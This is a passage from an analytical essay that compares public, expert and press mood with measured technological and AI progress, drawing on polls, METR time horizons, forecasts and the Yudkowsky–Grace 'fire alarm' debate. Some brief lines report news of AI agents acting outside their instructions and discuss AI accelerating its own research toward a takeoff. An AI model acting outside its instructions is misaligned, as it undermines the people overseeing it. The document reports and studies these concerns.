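Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute Pástor and Veronesi's explanation. Pástor and Veronesi mainly used a simplified version of their model, in which the economy has a single chance, on a fixed date, to adopt the technology. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the outcome from no adoption to adoption, so risk jumps and prices fall. Gutierrez and Ready reran the original computer code but let adoption happen at whatever time was best. Risk then rose gradually, and share prices climbed throughout the revolution without a crash. They did find crashes under extreme assumptions, which they consider implausible.

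They also found that the profitability of Nasdaq companies was falling sharply during the internet crash, so investors in 2000 to 2002 seem to have been reacting to bad news about business. If the original explanation were right, share prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising.

In Pástor and Veronesi's account, a crash can be a sign that a technology is about to spread everywhere, but Gutierrez and Ready's evidence indicates that the internet crash was a sign of poor profits. Gutierrez and Ready's account is better supported for that crash because they examined profits directly. Neither account implies that the technology had stopped advancing, and internet traffic did keep growing.

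### What investors pay for in boom years

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared American start-ups that first received venture capital in "hot" markets, when investors were funding many companies, with those first funded in quieter times. The hot-market start-ups were more likely to go bankrupt. But among the companies that went public, those first funded in hot markets were worth more on their first day of trading, had more patents, and received more citations to those patents.

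Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in hot markets back riskier and more original companies, since lower standards alone should not have made the survivors better than usual. This was especially true of the most experienced investors, so inexperienced newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison of patents covers only companies that went public, so it is limited evidence about a boom as a whole. For example, 10 of 100 start-ups might go public in a quiet year with five patents each, and 6 of 100 in a hot year with eight each. The hot-year companies would look more inventive, but they would have 48 patents in total, fewer than the quiet-year companies' 50. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, since companies patent many things that nobody uses.

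*Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011) explains why a boom might favour original ideas. A company with a radical technology usually needs several rounds of funding, and its first investors worry that nobody will pay for the later ones. If a company needs three more rounds and has a 90% chance of getting each, it has a 73% chance of getting them all. If the chance for each round drops to 60%, the chance of getting all three falls to 22%. A company that needs only one more round would see its chance fall only from 90% to 60%. Pessimism among investors can therefore cut off funding for long, original projects first, even if the science behind them is as promising as before.

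The opposite explanation is that inventions come first and attract the money. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) acknowledges this possibility. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf reviewed the later literature in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* and stressed that booms can change which companies get funded even when the opportunities stay the same. Two of the three also wrote the original studies, so their review isn't an independent check.

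A forecaster who sees a venture boom can thus expect more failures and also more unusual successes, and the boom may partly cause both. It doesn't show which companies, or even which technologies, will succeed.

### Counting technical books

Alexopoulos (2011), in *Read All about It!! What Happens Following a Technology Shock?*, used a less emotional measure, the number of new books published about technology. Publishers want to release a manual when people are starting to use a product, because that is when it will sell. The number of new titles should therefore rise at about the time a technology reaches the market, much later than research spending and many patents.

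Her book counts moved with research spending and scientific knowledge, and they matched the dates when new technologies went on sale. She then estimated how the economy responded to an unexpected rise in titles, using equations that relate each measure to past values of itself and the others. This method resembles the lead–lag test but handles several series at once. Productivity and investment rose after an increase in titles, and employment rose less. Information technology was an important source of economic ups and downs after the Second World War.

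The count of manuals is one of the few clear leading indicators, but only of productivity. It lags capability, because engineers have usually made a product work by the time a publisher commissions a manual. It also isn't really a measure of mood, since a manual for a database program shows that somebody has to use the program, whatever they feel about it. A count of excited magazine articles might have been a much worse predictor, given how early Fosdick thought publicity peaks.

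### Resistance as pain

Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology*, compares resistance to acute pain. Pain alerts a person to a problem, draws attention to the injured place and makes the person move differently. Bauer argues that resistance similarly alerts developers and governments to a problem, makes them examine what they are doing and leads them to change it. He objects to the habit of treating resistance as irrational and asks what it accomplishes.

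He chose nuclear power, computing and biotechnology because each had inspired talk of a new era and caused public controversy. They differ in how much choice they give people. A country either has nuclear power stations or doesn't, so opponents had one clear target and formed mass movements. Someone who dislikes computers can use them a little less, and opposition stayed local. Biotechnology lies between the two, since shoppers can choose among foods but not whether a company releases an altered organism nearby.

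Bauer also thought the public was reacting faster to each new technology. The table combines his dates for attention from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, with the peak of newspaper coverage in Germany (Italy for computing) and his estimates of the time from first innovation to public controversy in Europe.

| Technology | OECD attention begins | Press coverage peaks | Gap | Innovation to controversy |
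|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1956 | 1979 | 23 years | About 20 years |
| Information technology | 1971 | 1984 | 13 years | 12–15 years |
| Biotechnology | 1982 | 1989 | 7 years | 8–10 years |

The trend is striking, but it depends on the choice of dates. Bauer also lists an OECD publication on office automation in 1965, and counting from that date would lengthen the gap for information technology to 19 years. His press figures end around 1990, before the European dispute over genetically modified food, so biotechnology coverage may not have peaked in 1989. Newspaper coverage also measures attention, which can be favourable, rather than resistance.

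If Bauer is right that press coverage acts as feedback on "a process that is already under way", public mood should lag deployment. People rarely organise against a technology that has not come near them. Strong resistance would then be a sign that a technology is spreading rather than failing.

If the pain analogy holds, resistance would also be stronger where something really is wrong. Developers would then change what people objected to, and the technology would do better afterwards than it does in places where nobody complained. Evidence against the theory would include alarms about harmless things, serious faults that nobody protested, and resistance that stopped a technology without improving it.

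The evidence that resistance makes a technology healthier is mixed. American reactors ran much better after the accident at Three Mile Island led to reforms, as the theory predicts, though the accident alone may have been enough to prompt them, even without public opposition. France built reactors quickly to standard designs while opposition there was declining, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. The fears about recombinant DNA in the 1970s were largely a false alarm. Bauer himself notes that repetitive strain injury from using computers was widespread, and probably a greater risk to most people than nuclear fallout, but caused little concern. The long European resistance to genetically modified food mostly kept the crops out of fields.

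None of this refutes the analogy, because pain can also be misleading. People feel pain in limbs they have lost, and some serious illnesses don't hurt. Bauer proposes to study the useful functions of resistance first and to treat harmful resistance as a departure from the normal process. This is a reasonable research plan, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because resistance can be classed as normal or as a malfunction depending on whether it led to improvement. Bauer's *Atoms, bytes and genes* (2015) proposes using the level and scope of public controversy as an index of resistance. This would help if, before knowing the outcome, researchers recorded the index and said which faults they expected developers to fix.

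Resistance to a technology can point to a specific fault, so it makes sense to ask what people object to. The overall strength of the resistance is a much weaker guide to how fast the technology is improving.

### When mood changes progress

Bauer treats resistance as both a cause and an effect of what happens to a technology, and the same is true of enthusiasm. Gartner's analysts told Pollock and Williams that technology sellers sometimes change their plans to fit the hype cycle chart, and that some large American banks had based their innovation budgets partly on the chart. If banks buy a technology because analysts placed it on the chart's "slope of enlightenment", the technology will spread and the analysts will appear to have predicted it.

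Expectations can affect the whole economy before a technology exists. Economics Observatory compares this to someone who learns of a future pay rise and celebrates with a good meal right away. If people spend more because they expect new technology to make them richer, output may rise soon after optimism does, before the technology has contributed anything.

A correlation between mood and later progress can't show whether the mood reflected good judgement of the science or only affected funding. Suppose a research agency tosses a coin every January. If it lands heads, the agency announces that a field is about to take off and doubles its budget. If it lands tails, the agency announces that the field has stalled and leaves the budget alone. Double budgets produce two advances the following year and ordinary budgets produce one. The agency's mood will then have a correlation of +1 with the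 next year's progress, even though its announcements were random. Now suppose a donor makes up the difference whenever the coin lands tails. The field then makes two advances every year and the mood predicts nothing. If the announcements had instead been based on good judgement of the science, they would still have predicted which years went best after the donor stepped in.

The most valuable evidence therefore comes from real cases in which investment did not depend on mood. Pension funds, for example, may put more into venture capital simply because their other investments have grown. If start-ups become more inventive after such an inflow, the money probably helped cause it, since the pension funds had no special knowledge of the technology. On the Swiss internet link that Odlyzko studied, by contrast, investment did not drive use, so use would have grown in much the same way if the link's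 managers had been more pessimistic.

Forecasts are better evidence of foresight when they come from people with no influence over funding. If outsiders write down dated forecasts, keep them private and still do better than chance, they must have known something. Public statements by the head of a company are much weaker evidence, because they can bring in the money that makes them come true.

Researchers can also compare places that had the same technical knowledge but different moods, such as Britain and the United States after the Lighthill report on AI. These comparisons work better for deployment than for capability, because a country that stops funding research can still read other countries' results. Deployment does not carry over in this way, so farmers in Iowa can plant modified maize without it being grown in France.

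When people fear a technology, take precautions and then come to no harm, the fear may have been mistaken or the precautions may have worked. People can find out which by relaxing the precautions and seeing what happens. Recombinant DNA is a rare case where this was done. Its safety record continued after regulators relaxed the strict Asilomar rules, so those rules can't explain it.

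## Artificial intelligence since 2009: polls, forecasts and measured capability

Mood and progress are better documented for artificial intelligence than for any earlier technology. Researchers have coded thirty years of newspaper coverage, pollsters have repeated the same question since 2021, and forecasters have predicted dates for specific milestones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability often enough to compare it with all three.

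### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied all of the more than three million articles the New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three online workers to rate each one's attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. The workers also marked any specific hopes or concerns from a list. The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether the tone was optimistic or pessimistic.

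The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, when the second AI winter began. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Attention changed much more than tone. Optimistic articles consistently outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one over the thirty years.

The rise in attention began in 2009, three years before the result that many researchers treat as the start of the current boom. In autumn 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in recognising objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Someone counting articles would have had an early signal, though possibly by luck. Fast and Horvitz do not know what caused the rise. They note that neural networks were already reviving, and that a front-page story had covered a 2009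 meeting on the future of AI at Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the 2009 meeting. The tone of the coverage gave no such signal, because it was optimistic long before 2012 as well as afterwards.

The specific concerns are more informative than the overall tone. Worry that AI was making too little progress, which is an expectation, peaked in 1988, a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, so it lagged the bad news. The share of newspaper articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The newspaper figures are rough because they rest on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fear of losing control is a negative evaluation, but it makes sense only if AI may become powerful.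 The overall score doesn't separate expectations from evaluations, because it counts both a story about a technical breakthrough and a story about the benefits of driverless cars as optimism.

### One jump in public concern

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question measures how people feel about this increase, and they can answer it without any view of how fast AI is improving. The table combines results from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time.

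| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Longest time horizon of a model released by then |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | Seconds |
| December 2022 | 38% | Under a minute |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | About 4 minutes |
| August 2024 | 51% | 10–20 minutes |
| June 2025 | 50% | About 2 hours |
| June 2026 | 52% | At least 12 hours |

Concern rose by 14 points in the first half of 2023 and then stayed level, while the time horizon grew about 180-fold. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the December 2022 survey ran from the 12th to the 18th, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The jump therefore came as millions of people first tried a chatbot. In March 2023, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, and a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development. The jump came between two surveys that used the same question,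 so the different wording in 2021 does not explain it.

Average concern stayed level, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Concern therefore kept growing by some measures, but these increases are small beside the change in capability.

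Americans used AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. The share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between the same two Quinnipiac polls, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of adults used chatbots every day. The growing dislike was therefore a poor guide to AI's deployment as well as its capability.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics about AI, cites surveys in about 30 countries. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and the share who said these products made them nervous also rose slightly, to 52%. People in Southeast Asia were much more positive than people in North America. Many of the same models are available in both regions, so this difference must come mostly from something other than the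 models' capability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do software and research tasks that take them from a few seconds to many hours, and records how long each task takes. An AI model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success at each task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of two hours.

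METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and an experienced one might need much less. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do any two-hour piece of office work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals.

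The next table gives horizons in minutes for the same models on METR's first two sets of tasks. Most figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Released | Original 170 tasks | Expanded 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
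| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not tested | About 720 |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a third set of tasks, which included harder ones. They also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### How far the task sets can be compared

METR changed its tasks between its first and latest figures, though people often divide one by the other as if they were directly comparable. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. A doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about 47 hours, so the two figures don't fit that trend. The change of tasks may be one reason.

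The earlier change of tasks shows how much this can matter. When METR expanded the set, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

The measurement is weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours measured with this set were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

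The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A large systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

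The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, the table overstates the gains of 2023 and 2024 relative to those of 2025.

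Even so, public concern does not track capability. On the expanded set alone, horizons grew about 12-fold between February 2025 and February 2026. Even if the 27-hour estimate were three times too high, horizons would have grown ninefold since March 2025. Pew's measure of concern changed by two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which is within the margin of error.

A deeper objection is that the length of a task may not be a good unit of capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can show which of two models is better but not how many times better. On this view, "12-fold" describes only the length of the tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more practical complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), where he compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about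 their own research work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

METR's newer tests show the same pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they were improving on such hard-to-score tasks too, according to Kinniment and colleagues. Capability in late 2026 was therefore very uneven and was growing fastest where a computer could check the answer.

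### Expert forecasts and what happened

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to perform various tasks. Two later forecasting exercises asked about tests with clear scores. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest in which paid forecasters predicted results for June 2022. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters. The table also includes a promise by Ford.

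| Forecast | Milestone | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | A program beat professionals in 2019 |
| Researchers, 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2025 |
| Researchers, 2016 | Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Researchers, 2016 | Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | 2025 |
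| Ford, 2016 | Offer rides in cars without a steering wheel | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| Paid forecasters, 2021 | Score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Paid forecasters, 2021 | Recognise images that someone has subtly altered to fool the program, by June 2022 | 70% | 66% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 |

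These rows are a selection, so they can't show how accurate experts were on average. In early 2023, Patrick Levermore did a fairer test by scoring all the 2016 researchers' forecasts about specific tasks. He judged that they had expected nine of the milestones by then and that ten had happened. Making all their timelines 50% longer or a third shorter would have made the forecasts less accurate. This group therefore did not always underestimate AI over the first six years, contrary to the popular belief about experts. Their largest known errors came later and concern advanced mathematics.

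Physical tasks explain most of the delays. Solving half of a set of mathematics problems is impressive for a program, but a self-driving car has to be far more reliable, because it meets rare events on ordinary streets and a mistake can kill someone. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, close to the dates that optimists had given. It did not reach 250,000 paid rides a week until 2025, and those were all in a handful of cities. The optimists were therefore nearly right about when the cars would work in one favourable place, but they expected them to spread much faster than they did.

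The surveys also show what experts expected of AI as a whole. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast had changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022, despite several major advances, before it changed by thirteen in a little over a year. Experts revised their expectations at about the same time as public concern jumped, apparently because both groups had seen the new products.

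The median researcher in all three surveys gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction), even though the date by which researchers expected powerful AI shifted by thirteen years. Their level of worry was therefore a poor guide to how soon they expected it.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were less worried about AI than the AI experts were. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.4%, compared with 3% among the experts. They also expected slower progress on mathematics tests than the experts did, and their forecasts on those tests were less accurate. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later checked individual results, it found no clear relation between how worried participants were and how accurately they forecast the next few years.

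In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and raised it to more than 100 hours. By November, METR's measured figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to harder tasks and covered only public models. Still, Cotra, whose forecasts had often been too low, seems to have overcorrected because of one very uncertain measurement.

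Around the same time, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of the companies' spending on computing. In November, METR still found growth of tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, but the forecast covers another year.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

Expectations slumped twice during the boom. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller advance than its predecessors had been. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of AlexNet's creators, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text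 in an enormous collection. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

The reports were largely right about Orion, which was a modest improvement when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But companies had started to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In December 2024, about six weeks after the first reports, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained this way. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that earlier language models had done poorly on, o3 scored 76%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that May.

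METR's measurements also show that progress sped up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. Sutskever was right about a known method, as Lighthill and Rutherford had been, but other people applied his judgement to the whole field.

### The reaction to GPT-5

In August 2025, the botched launch of GPT-5 convinced many people that AI was nearing its limits. Specialists had better reasons to lower their expectations. In *tdko's Shortform*, on an online forum, tdo (2025) posted METR's result for GPT-5's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. It was 2 hours 17 minutes, only about a quarter above the previous best. Another user replied that no model that year was likely to have eight times GPT-5's horizon, which a well-known scenario of very rapid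 progress seemed to require. Greenblatt had thought that an eight-hour horizon might be possible by then.

The forum user was right. By the end of 2025 the best model had about twice GPT-5's time horizon on the original tasks. But doubling in three and a half months was still fast, and six months after GPT-5 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight hours that Greenblatt had considered. In August 2025 it was therefore reasonable to give up the most extreme forecasts, but not to conclude that progress was stopping. Readers could not learn this distinction from general news about the mood, because both conclusions sounded like disappointment.

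Rapid progress followed both slumps in mood, which seems to support the contrarian claim, but horizons also grew quickly after ChatGPT made people enthusiastic in 2023. When a technology advances throughout a period, progress will follow any mood. The contrarian claim also requires slow progress after high optimism, and METR has measured no slow period since 2023.

The claim that mood lags progress fits expectations better than it fits public evaluation. Researchers brought their dates forward after ChatGPT, and forecasters moved theirs later or earlier after each new METR result. Public evaluation jumped once and then hardly responded to three years of measured gains, so the claim explains little about it. Only newspapers' attention to AI after 2009 gives some support to the claim that mood leads progress, and newspapers can pay attention to AI without being optimistic about it.

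### Public opinion in autumn 2026

By September 2026 the news was full of warnings about AI agents acting outside their instructions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Despite a summer of alarming news, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 53%, close to the 55% recorded in March.

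Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of all respondents thought so in a February survey. The polls offered different answer choices, so the match is partly luck, but there is no sign of a large change during the year.

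People who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its speed with the speed they would like, not predicting what it will do. When forecasters ask the public what AI will be able to do, the answers are usually cautious. Stanford HAI compares the public with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, who consistently predicted faster progress. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the public expected 10%. (The list of highlights in Stanford HAI's report says 80% for the experts, which appears to be a misprint.) Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. A typical American therefore thought AI was moving too quickly and expected less of it than the experts did.

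The gap in evaluation is much wider. In the AI Index's figures, 73% of experts and 23% of the public thought AI would improve how people do their jobs. For the economy the figures were 69% and 21%, and for medical care 84% and 44%. Both groups were pessimistic about elections, with only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expecting a positive effect. These numbers appear in a 2026 report, but Pew collected them between August and October 2024, before o3 and the warnings of 2026. The experts were mostly people who had published or presented at AI conferences. The survey therefore doesn't measure what experts thought two years later, or what staff at the leading companies thought at any time.

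### Alarm among insiders

Some of the people closest to the technology were more worried in autumn 2026 than the public was. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Fortune noted that even leaders of the companies were calling for a slowdown. Like Paul Christiano in Toronto, these people had very high expectations of the technology and a very negative view of it.

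Part of the alarm followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in early November, for which Anthropic had given METR unusual access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It also found that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts AI far beyond human ability within a year.

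Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, writes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that he became much more confident that AI will soon do all the work of AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more discoveries, and those discoveries have to improve the models enough to start the next round. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and it could run short. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out the strongest version of this objection, but he still considers a later shortage plausible.

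Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers were like someone following physics journals in 1940, or internet investors who couldn't see network operators' traffic figures. Secrecy makes insiders' opinions more valuable, because they have seen things others haven't, but it also makes exaggeration harder to detect. Talk of extraordinary models can attract investors, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. Employees who call a product too dangerous to release are less obviously helping to sell it, but they talk to one another, so their opinions aren't independent.

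The timing also limits the alarm's value as a guide to future progress. METR estimates that the faster pace began around October 2025, about a year before the alarm became widely known. So far, insiders' expectations look like a lagging indicator that reaches the public late. They will prove to be a leading indicator only if AI research speeds up further after autumn 2026, and even then the insiders may have known nothing that METR's published measurements did not already show.

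## Using public and expert mood when setting AI safety priorities

People who fund AI safety research, carry it out or make laws about AI have to decide how to respond when the mood changes. They could have concluded that there was more time after GPT-5's poor reception in August 2025, and that there was hardly any after the warnings of autumn 2026. Either reaction makes sense only if mood is good evidence about when a takeoff will come.

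### How far a slump should change an estimate

Suppose a funder puts the chance of an AI takeoff within five years at 20%. The funder also expects a slump in mood 30% of the time if a takeoff is that near and 40% of the time if it is not. In 1,000 worlds that fit these beliefs, a takeoff is near in 200, and 60 of those have a slump. It is not near in the other 800, and 320 of those have a slump. A takeoff is therefore near in 60 of the 380 worlds with a slump, or about 16%, so seeing a slump lowers the funder's estimate by only about four points. Seeing no slump would raise it to about 23% (140 of 620).

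The change is small because slumps are nearly as common before a takeoff as when none is near. A slump that feels dramatic should count no more than a mild one unless dramatic slumps are much rarer before a takeoff. To bring the estimate down from 20% to 5%, slumps would have to be almost five times as common when no takeoff is near, and nothing in the history of nuclear energy, computing or biotechnology suggests such a ratio. Even the gap between 30% and 40% may overstate how informative mood is. AI capability kept growing quickly after the slumps of 2024 and 2025, so someone could reasonably set the two figures equal, in which case a slump would not change the estimate.

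People can also count the same slump several times. Two independent slumps would lower the estimate to about 12%, but ten gloomy articles about one product launch are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because their writers saw the same launch and read one another's work.

A direct measurement can be much more informative than mood. Suppose evaluators find that AI time horizons are doubling twice as fast as before, and that they would find this 60% of the time if a takeoff were near and 15% of the time if it were not. The estimated probability of a near takeoff then rises from 20% to 50%. If a slump in mood had come first, it would rise to 43%, and few funders would act differently at 43% than at 50%. Real measurements have faults, but other researchers can check METR's results, which they can't do with a mood.

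Alarm among staff at AI companies could be an exception. It would be strong evidence if they rarely became alarmed without having seen something new. Outsiders don't know how often staff become alarmed for other reasons, so the sensible response is to press for the results behind the alarm.

### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay that people who accept the need to prepare for very capable AI, but want to wait for a clear sign that it is close, will not get that sign in time. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Advances in AI don't have this effect because people can always dispute what they mean. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that machines could play chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky also thinks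 most experts judge how far away a breakthrough is by whether they could achieve it with their current tools. But the date depends on what the best-informed people know, so the breakthrough will look distant to everyone else until shortly before it happens.

He suggests a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. The test is to imagine that everyone on Earth gave the same odds they do and agreed on how to respond. If acting would then feel easy, fear of other people's opinions is holding them back. He also borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start planning at once.

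Grace (2021), who led the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious. But she doubts that people need an alarm, or that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment he cites, participants seated with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. In her experience, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it may be smoke, and a third goes to look. She thinks concern about the ozone layer grew in a similar way. A few worried scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their theory in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

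Grace also points out that people build alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the bell rings largely because staff enforce a rule that someone wrote long ago. Whoever wrote it was not in a smoky room and had no reason to be embarrassed. She therefore recommends that people with nothing to fear write cautious policies well before an emergency. For example, a government could decide now that inspectors must examine a company's safety measures once its models can complete research projects that take a skilled person a month. People would still argue about whether a model had met the condition, but they would no longer have to decide under pressure whether meeting it mattered.

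Concern about AI has built up gradually since 2017, which supports Grace's account of how concern grows. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling on the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him. But events also support Yudkowsky's doubt that everyone will recognise the danger at the same time. The next day President Donald Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Grace concedes that the gradual process doesn't look obviously good enough for AI. She and Yudkowsky disagree about how people come to face a danger, but both advise against waiting until everyone is worried.

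### Past hype and past deference

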